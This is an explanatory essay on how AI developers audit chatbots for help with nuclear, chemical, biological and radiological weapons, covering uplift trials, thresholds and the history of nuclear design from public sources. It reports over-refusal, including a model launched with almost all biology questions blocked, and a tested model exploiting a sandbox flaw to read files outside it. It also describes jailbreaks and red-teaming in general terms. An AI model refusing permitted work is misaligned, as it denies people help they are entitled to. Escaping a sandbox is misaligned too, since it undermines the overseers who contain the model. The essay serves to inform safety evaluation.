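# Chatbots and instructions for nuclear and other mass-casualty weapons: why this fear shapes AI safety audits

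## What is the fear, and what does a safety audit check?

Before companies release a chatbot, they test how much it might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In the simplest case, a person asks the chatbot how to build a nuclear device, and it either declines or explains. The fear is that a good explanation, available to anyone at any time, would let one person or a small group do what has so far taken a state, or at least a team of specialists. The fear extends to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which people in the field group with nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. It is fairly easy to check whether a chatbot declines, but harder to judge how much the answer matters, because a person who has instructions is still a long way from having a weapon.

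### How a model comes to contain the answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers build it in two main stages. In the first, they run the program through billions or trillions of examples, and it adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts well how a text continues. A program can't reliably predict the next line of a chemistry textbook without learning some chemistry, so it picks up technical knowledge even though nobody teaches it the subject separately. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text beforehand, but this helps only so far because much of the science behind weapons is also used to make medicines or run power stations.

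In the second stage, the developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants and penalises the others. This is mostly where models learn to refuse requests. The training changes what a model tends to produce but leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results published with a new Claude model that September, illustrates this with two models that have identical parameters, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They differ only in the safeguards that Anthropic puts around them. The company also keeps versions with no safeguards, which are useful for testing what the model would produce if the safeguards failed.

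These safeguards sometimes fail. A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is any way of getting a model to give an answer it should refuse. As a second line of defence, developers add a classifier, a separate program that labels conversations, for example as concerning or harmless, and can cut an answer off. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, a paper from a nonproliferation research centre, described OpenAI's chatbot starting a reply and then deleting it after the classifier flagged the text. Stewart also pointed out a weakness in classifiers. They learn from examples of bad output that somebody has to think of first, and they may miss questions in less common languages.

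A drawback of strict safeguards is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Stewart gave the example of a nonproliferation researcher who cannot get help analysing a text about proliferation. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart. Safeguards are optional for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because whoever runs the model can leave out the classifier.

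### Why the bomb is the emblem and biology gets the tests

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines four kinds of weapon by how they cause harm. Chemical weapons injure through a toxic reaction in the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that come from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or contamination. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion, producing blast, heat and radiation. The study counted only scenarios aimed at a hundred casualties or more.

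Public discussion tends to use nuclear weapons as shorthand for all mass-casualty weapons. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first framework for catastrophic risks, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) summarized the part on these weapons as the distribution of "harmful nuclear or biological weapons info". This is probably just because nuclear weapons are more familiar. Most people know roughly what a nuclear bomb does, and the idea that only a secret formula keeps more people from building one is about as old as the bomb.

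AI developers test less for nuclear risks than for biological ones. OpenAI's first framework tracked nuclear threats in one category with chemical, biological and radiological ones. The company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* kept biological and chemical capabilities among the dangers it measures most closely, but moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of topics for further research. Similarly, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model lists ten separate biological evaluations, but has only one section on chemical risks and one on radiological and nuclear risks together. Gupta and colleagues did cover all four domains, but their nuclear scenario involved only acquiring material and moving it across a border, with no production step.

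OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, puts biology before chemistry because a biological attack could be more severe. For nuclear weapons, it cites the amount of expertise needed, much of it classified, and physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. It adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers affect how likely a chatbot-assisted bomb is, but classification affects whether a private company can test for that danger, and difficulty in testing doesn't mean the danger is small.

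### Four links between an answer and a catastrophe

For a chatbot's answer to end in mass death, four things have to be true:

1. The model answers.
2. The answer is correct.
3. The answer adds to what the person could already find.
4. The person can act on it.

Stewart asked much the same in 2024: whether a model can produce relevant output at all, whether it does more than repackage what is already online, and whether it can pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through lab work and seldom write down. Stewart thought it disproportionate, in most cases, to stop a model from outlining the general steps of a production process, since books and websites probably contain them already. The questions are more useful today than that judgment, which concerned the far weaker models of early 2024.

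A content test checks whether a model produces dangerous text. In the simplest version, the tester sends a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. In a more thorough version, a red team looks for failures by playing the attacker and trying to get round the safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how GAO investigators used this method to get feasible attack plans from four leading chatbots, though the plans were for a conventional bomb and attacks on the power grid, not for a CBRN weapon. A high refusal rate can overstate how safe a model is. If a model answers one dangerous request in a hundred, at random, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

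Judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct takes an expert, or a set of questions with known answers that a program can mark. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. In the summer of 2025, the chatbot produced a plan for a massacre that frightened him. A layperson might have been just as frightened, but could not have judged whether the plan would work. A novice attacker can't judge that either, and may spend weeks following a mistake that the chatbot stated confidently.

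Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources, so testing it requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. Gupta and colleagues had participants with little scientific training draft attack plans, some using only an ordinary search engine and others using a model as well. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers think red teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but cannot by itself show that novices in general do better with the model than without it. In their own results, for example, model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Trials with human participants have been scarce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared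 seven leading developers and found one such trial at Anthropic and none at the other six.

An audit's result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Gupta and colleagues compared models with public tools such as internet search. OpenAI compares its models with the tools that existed in 2021, before ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's rule, a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds nothing to what last year's chatbots offered, and a developer cannot excuse its own model on the grounds that a rival's offers the same help. The rule is less useful to a government that wants to know how much difference one more release would make.

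Whether the person can act on the answer is the hardest thing to test, because nobody may run the experiment to its end. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills, or ask experts to estimate the probability that a written plan would succeed. People who doubt the danger usually base their case on the skill and materials that no text supplies. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the point about skill, arguing that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions for a biological task. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry. It is weaker evidence about pathogens, which require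 different skills, and hardly any evidence about nuclear weapons, because fissile material is an obstacle however well the amateur has studied.

Developers use such evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they promise stronger protection. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the next one, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had the ability, even without a demonstration of it.

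### When the model acts by itself

All four links depend on a person who means harm and asks for help. Other tests examine what a model does when it acts by itself, running programs and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's framework distinguishes what a system might "help someone do" from what it "might be able to do on its own".

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains content tests, human-run biological evaluations and tests of autonomous action, and the results of one kind of test can't be inferred from another. On the content tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Separately, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Asking the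 model about weapons would not have revealed this behavior, and a model that refused every such question might still do the same. Concerns about weapons and autonomous action overlap at the top of OpenAI's CBRN scale, which includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could finish making a biological threat without human intervention.

### Who does the checking

People use "safety audit" for any structured check of a model for dangerous behaviour, whoever carries it out. Developers do most of this checking themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of its September 2026 models in-house, and OpenAI's framework provides only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. Developers have the best access, since they can switch the safeguards off and test at every stage of training, but they also want to sell the product.

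Governments also test models. According to Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, those three companies have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving unreleased models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose concerns include chemical and biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute spent several months testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards for this work, as well as models without any guardrails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before release.

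Independent checks come from outside both the company and the government. The research group METR tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's judgment on chemical and biological weapons. An outside expert hired by the developer, like Relman, is only partly independent.

Brundage and colleagues want stricter terms. Evaluation measures a property of a model or company, and verification confirms that a particular claim is true. Testing how well a model answers virology questions would be evaluation, while confirming that a promised classifier runs on every conversation would be verification. They call both assessments, and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. Little of today's checking would qualify, because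 most third-party assessments, they find, rely on public information and public products. When a developer does give assessors access, it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what they publish. Outside checking is even harder for CBRN weapons. Developers withhold the details of the attacks they test against, for fear of instructing an attacker, so an outsider with only the published documents cannot tell whether the company tested for the right ones.

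## How much of a nuclear weapon is a matter of information?

A chatbot mainly supplies information, so how much it could help someone build a nuclear weapon depends on how much of the task can be done with information. American officials were already interested in this question in the 1960s, when one of the country's weapons laboratories asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only open literature.

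### Designs from public sources

The Livermore laboratory in California called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, has collected what is public about it. In the spring of 1964, two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, set out to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. They had to avoid secret information, but could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions wouldn't reveal that they were on the right track. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected.

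Dobson and Selden thought their final design was credible even without a test explosion. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The report concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

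Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks people read too much into the experiment's result. Most of the laboratory's evaluation is still secret. In the fragments that survive, two reviewers disagree with some of the designers' numbers and call their confidence in the yield unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. The Archive has since published a briefing in which Frank calls the experiment a success, but the calculations behind that verdict remain secret. The experiment is good evidence that by 1967 very able physicists could reach a plausible design from public sources, but much weaker evidence that the design would have worked.

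In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, tried something similar for a term paper. The physicist Freeman Dyson co-taught his seminar on arms control. According to Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips found almost everything he needed in public sources and made a shrewd guess at the rest. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Similar challenge three decades later* adds that he got one practical answer by telephoning a company. He got an A and much press attention, and people on campus argued for months about whether the bomb would work. Wellerstein is unsure about this design, as he is about Livermore's, because nobody can be confident in an untested bomb.

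Time reported that the government classified the paper even though all its sources were public. Under US law, information on nuclear weapons design can be Restricted Data, which is secret by default no matter who produces it.

### From a design to a weapon

Neither project built a bomb or had any fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear explosion needs. The Livermore design took about three person-years. An appendix to the report estimated what a small country would need to make five to ten weapons a year. Most of the expense was in making plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, in the money of the time, and another $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people.

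A terrorist group couldn't build such plants, so it would have to steal the material or buy stolen material. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarizes workshops that the forum, an industry body of AI developers, held with nuclear security experts in 2025. It concludes that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. It therefore suggests that testing the defences of nuclear facilities may be more useful than testing models for nuclear knowledge. This conclusion is convenient for AI companies, but it matches Livermore's finding about costs.

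The workshops also identified a risk from information about nuclear sites, which are protected partly by outsiders not knowing their layouts, transport schedules and security arrangements. The civilian nuclear industry has long been fairly open with the public, which was less risky when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. A model that combines thousands of scattered documents might reveal a weakness that no single document shows, and an audit limited to questions about bomb design would miss this risk.

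Making fissile material is also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, visible infrastructure, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, but they can still miss secret programmes, as they largely missed Iraq's before 1991.

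Allison and Herzog worry that AI will help states hide such programmes, and they express the contest as a simple difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Allison and Herzog's "relative advantage index" is a state's ability to hide a secret programme minus the rest of the world's ability to detect it. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30, in the detectors' favour. In their scenarios, evasion grows along an S-shaped curve as AI improves, while detection rises in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. If evasion overtakes detection, the index turns positive and a secret programme is more likely to succeed. The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. It also concerns states, which have engineers and budgets that a lone attacker lacks.

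A state that wants reliable weapons also has to test them. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers got their confidence from thousands of test explosions. A terrorist may not need that confidence, since even a very inefficient bomb could kill a great many people in the right place. A terrorist's design problem is therefore easier than a state's, but the shortage of material remains.

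### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is a harder obstacle to assess. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb-making depends on it so heavily that, if the designers died without successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapon. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they gave the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child by handing over a list of instructions.

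The Soviet Union had something close to a full set of instructions. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing skill doesn't explain the whole delay.

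Livermore's early history shows the effect of skill more clearly. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in a CIA journal, describes how the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had put on paper. Its first two test weapons fizzled, and one didn't even knock over its tower. The designers had made the work harder by trying novel materials and techniques, but they had both fissile material and secret documents.

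Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive, but probably doesn't stop it. American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty designers of that standard. States usually acquire such skill through people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost always sent their own scientists abroad for training and then brought them home. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

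A chatbot might supply the part of an experienced colleague's knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Carrigan quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People can get some skills only by practising, but a lot of what experienced workers know would fit in a sentence or two, and they have never had a reason to write it down.

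Some evidence suggests that models already have practical knowledge of this kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test on the practical side of making a biological threat, which includes some answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. Every model in the comparison scored above 63 per cent, the 80th percentile for experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. These tests can only cover knowledge that fits into a written answer, and a person who knows why an experiment failed may still lack the manual skill to repeat it.

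Models may also be able to put into words what experts struggle to explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a general study of knowledge transfer, reports that a model can learn from experts' decisions, describe the knowledge behind them, and so help novices. This requires a record of experts at work, which is much easier to find for ordinary laboratory biology than for nuclear weapons design.

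Skill can also become less important without AI. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it.

### Where the obstacle lies for each kind of weapon

Stewart's framework lists five ways a model could help with production: outlining the process, troubleshooting it, writing code to simulate it, designing parts, and sending those parts off for manufacture. The framework leaves a comparison of the weapon types to later work, but the list helps with one. All five kinds of help are worth most where know-how is the obstacle, and least where the obstacle is a substance under guard. In rough terms, the obstacles compare like this:

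| Weapon | Material | Equipment | Skill | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Scarce and heavily guarded | Large plant, unless someone steals the material | Many specialist trades | Basics public, details secret |
| Radiological | Strong sources are regulated | Modest | Mainly safe handling | Largely public |
| Chemical | Some ingredients are regulated | Considerable for large quantities | Chemistry and safe handling | Largely public |
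| Biological | Living agents multiply | Much of it is ordinary laboratory equipment | Demanding, and hard to learn alone | Much of it public, but practical details are scattered |

Biological weapons worry many analysts most because skill and scattered practical detail account for more of the difficulty of making them, and because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released. Nothing limits them quite the way fissile material limits nuclear weapons. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* judges that technical barriers currently make it very unlikely that a lone attacker could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. One barrier is identifying a suitable pathogen, which is largely a problem of information, and GovAI thinks future AI systems might weaken it.

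According to point.free's blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons, with a budget of more than ten million dollars a year. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon. The post argues that this was because living material spoils very easily, not because the group lacked information. Even so, RAND's paper on biological risk suggests that a patient adviser could have talked the group through its failures, because words can convey many of the things such projects need to succeed. But a novice may still be unable to carry out accurate instructions.

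The comparison also doesn't predict test results very well. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, where the information is largely public.

### Is public information harmless?

Stopping a chatbot from repeating information may seem pointless if a library already holds it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that much, if not all, of the dual-use biology that chatbots offer is available to anyone with above-average search skills. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Hooker, 2024) reviewed the research of the time and found that it did not point to an immediate risk from language models. The models it covered are now long out of date, but the argument about public information does not depend on how good the model is. Some laws reflect a version of this argument by excluding help that consists of publicly available information.

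The usual reply is that finding, ordering, correcting and explaining scattered facts is itself a useful service, and often a laborious one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, who sees a stark difference between asking one question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The Bulletin's wording partly supports this, since it refers to above-average search skills, which most people don't have. In the Nth Country Experiment, which people often cite to show that there were no secrets left, three gifted physicists needed three years to turn public literature into a design. A model that did much of that work in an afternoon would have added no new fact, but it would have saved them most of the three years.

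OpenAI's scale for CBRN risk partly supports each side. Its lowest tier includes gathering public information within a field. The next tier covers expert-like help that a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or online, and that lets a novice troubleshoot successfully and make a known biological or chemical threat. One conversation can move from the first kind of help to the second, for example from summarizing a textbook chapter to explaining why the user's third attempt failed, which probably isn't on any website.

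Anyone who argues that a chatbot is harmless because its information is public has to show that novices with a search engine get about as far in the same amount of time as novices with the model, including when something goes wrong. Finding each of the chatbot's sentences online isn't enough. Anyone who argues that the chatbot is dangerous has to show that it gets novices past a step where they would otherwise have failed, and that no later step would have stopped them anyway. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* offers evidence on the first point for biology, but its tasks took place on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench. The second point is much harder to establish for nuclear weapons, because someone would have to explain how a better-informed attacker gets the plutonium or uranium.

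## Why did weapons instructions become a standard test, and what depends on the result?

OpenAI tested a model for weapons knowledge before it published a policy on catastrophic risk. In the months before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks and asked them to find the worst things the model could do. Within a few years, companies were using similar tests to help decide how to release their most capable models.

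### The GPT-4 tests

In *What happened when WMD experts tried ...*, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI affects the risk of unintended conflict. Other testers were experts in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. Kahn spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training. She was looking for anything that made it "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google", and she didn't find much. The step-by-step detail of the answers seemed a little new to her, but not alarming.

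OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 sounds more worrying. Its three pages on weapons proliferation describe a model that could suggest vulnerable public targets, outline what a radiological device consists of, and rework some published biochemical compounds, including harmful ones. The model also gave useful feedback on users' plans for acquiring materials. According to the card, the main risk was that GPT-4 could quickly provide "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that non-experts could follow.

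The card also noted that information is only one of several "ingredients" a proliferator needs. Yong-Bee Lim, of the Council on Strategic Risks, was glad OpenAI had pointed this out. As far as he could tell, the model didn't supply the scientific steps that lead from acquiring materials to developing an agent and distributing it.

The system card mostly lists what the model would produce, whereas Kahn was asking what the model offered beyond a search engine, so the two don't really contradict each other. Nobody had rigorously tested Kahn's question, so the evidence for "faster than Google" was the testers' impression. Outsiders couldn't check that impression because OpenAI published few examples from the weapons tests. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the work, wrote that the aim was to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors".

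Kahn thought the exercise was worthwhile but only exploratory. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, couldn't recall another developer describing such risks in a real system in this much detail. He also warned that internal testing can put pressure on a company to "shove things under the rug". Much of the format has lasted. Experts still test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the public gets a summary without the dangerous details.

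### Reasons for choosing this content

A chatbot can do harm in many ways, so it isn't obvious why weapons should get so much of the attention. Some of the reasons are on record. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant ability closely.
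- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm comes at once, or nobody can stop it once it has begun.

Severity is therefore a documented reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily meet the severity criterion, yet OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its list of closely tracked risks in 2025. Estimates of severity are also rough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's own estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data.

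Ease of testing is also a documented reason, at least in the form of the second criterion, though refusals are much easier to measure than real help. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark model refused 98 per cent of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI trains its models to decline high-risk questions and routinely checks that they do, even though it can't fully study how much a model would help. There is therefore no routine measure of how much those refusals matter.

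Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that developers' safety frameworks should cover CBRN threats, because AI could lower the barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction. This consensus doesn't settle which answers to withhold. Even specialists in nonproliferation disagree about that, as Stewart's objection to blocking general outlines shows.

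Agreement about the extreme cases probably also made weapons attractive as test material. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a stranger produce a nerve agent, so a tester can mark such an answer as a failure without first settling a moral argument. Political persuasion is much more contested, and OpenAI dropped it from the framework in the same revision, which seems to support this explanation, though the company gave other reasons. It said that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions.

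Secrecy law is a weaker explanation, because the American law on Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons information but not biology, where developers do most of their testing. The law does give companies a good reason to make their models refuse to share nuclear weapons information. Secrecy also makes it harder to test models on nuclear weapons, which is why Anthropic worked with the US government on its nuclear classifier.

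Political appeal is the most speculative of the usual explanations. GPT-4 came out amid comparisons with the dawn of the nuclear age, and a company that tests for weapons of mass destruction looks responsible to politicians of any party, but this doesn't prove a motive. Companies did not begin these tests to comply with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which named these weapons among the dangers of AI, because it came seven months after GPT-4. Governments have influenced the choice of tests since then. OpenAI says it considers feedback from the US government and "relevant legal and policy mandates" when choosing which risks to track.

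According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks also influenced governments, serving as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements and includes CBRN among the risks it covers. Whatever the original reasons for testing, a company that stopped testing its models for weapons risks today would have to answer to regulators.

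### From a test to a release rule

When testers reported their findings on GPT-4, OpenAI had no published rule for acting on them. Anthropic published such a rule for its own models in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its first framework that December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, among them Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

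OpenAI's 2025 framework describes how a test result is supposed to lead to a decision. The company first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. If the results are unclear, the company can order "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory studies by an outside group. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the committee's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

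A model that crosses a threshold can usually still be released. At OpenAI's "High" level, the company must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model to the public. To show that they are sufficient, it can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch attackers before they do too much harm, or that only trusted people have access. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards even during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

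Other developers also tie thresholds to safeguards. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to appropriate safeguards once a model crosses a critical threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows a dangerous model to go ahead once Meta has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. So a bad result on a weapons test mainly affects which safeguards a company adds and who may use the model.

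### Novices, experts and nuclear weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most companies defined their biological thresholds in similar ways, with slight variations. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The current frameworks still have a lot in common, but they differ in the kind of user they describe.

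The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two weapons thresholds. The first concerns models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The second concerns models that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a novel weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

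OpenAI draws a similar line. A model reaches its High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human help.

These definitions are less exact than they sound. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the High threshold might mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, even the smaller share could be serious if it includes the few people who want to cause mass death. A test with a few dozen volunteers would probably not detect an effect that rare.

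Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines attackers by their resources. Its threshold covers help that would enable "low to medium resourced actors" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A trained virologist working alone with little money might count as such an actor, despite not being a novice. In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

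Meta considers both low-skill and high-skill attackers, including states, and assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of the attack scenarios it developed with experts. Amazon's threshold concerns models that could guide malicious actors in developing and deploying CBRN weapons. Gupta and colleagues, whose study applies Amazon's approach, interpret the major frameworks as focusing mainly on non-experts who receive expert-level instruction.

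| Developer | Weapons named in the threshold | Main attackers considered | Nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, well-funded teams | No threshold of its own |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Novices at High, experts at Critical | Separate research category |
| Google DeepMind | All four CBRN types | Actors with low to medium resources | Part of the combined threshold |
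| Meta | Chemical and biological | Low-skill and high-skill, including states | Not among the main risk areas |
| Amazon | All four CBRN types | Mainly non-experts | Part of the combined threshold |

A model that helps novices mainly increases the number of possible attackers, because far more people have a science degree than could design a new pathogen. A model that helps experts might make the worst possible attack worse. This second danger is harder to test, because examiners can check instructions for a known weapon against an established method but have no such reference for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

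The kind of attacker a company has in mind also affects how well it guards the model against theft. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends only a moderately high level of security at its CBRN threshold, partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. That reasoning is sensible for lone attackers, but less reassuring if a capable thief passes the model on to them.

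The frameworks treat nuclear weapons differently. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). Its 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons, although the company still tests for radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's research category covers help with making a radiological threat, and help that enables or significantly speeds up a nuclear threat while the attacker remains undetected. If a model had such abilities, the company would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

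A framework limited to chemical and biological weapons gives a company less reason to look for the kind of radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found, though there is a reasonable case for concentrating on biology. Amazon responded to the finding by training the model further and updating its content filter. When the researchers retested the model before its wider release, it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

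### When a company could not rule it out

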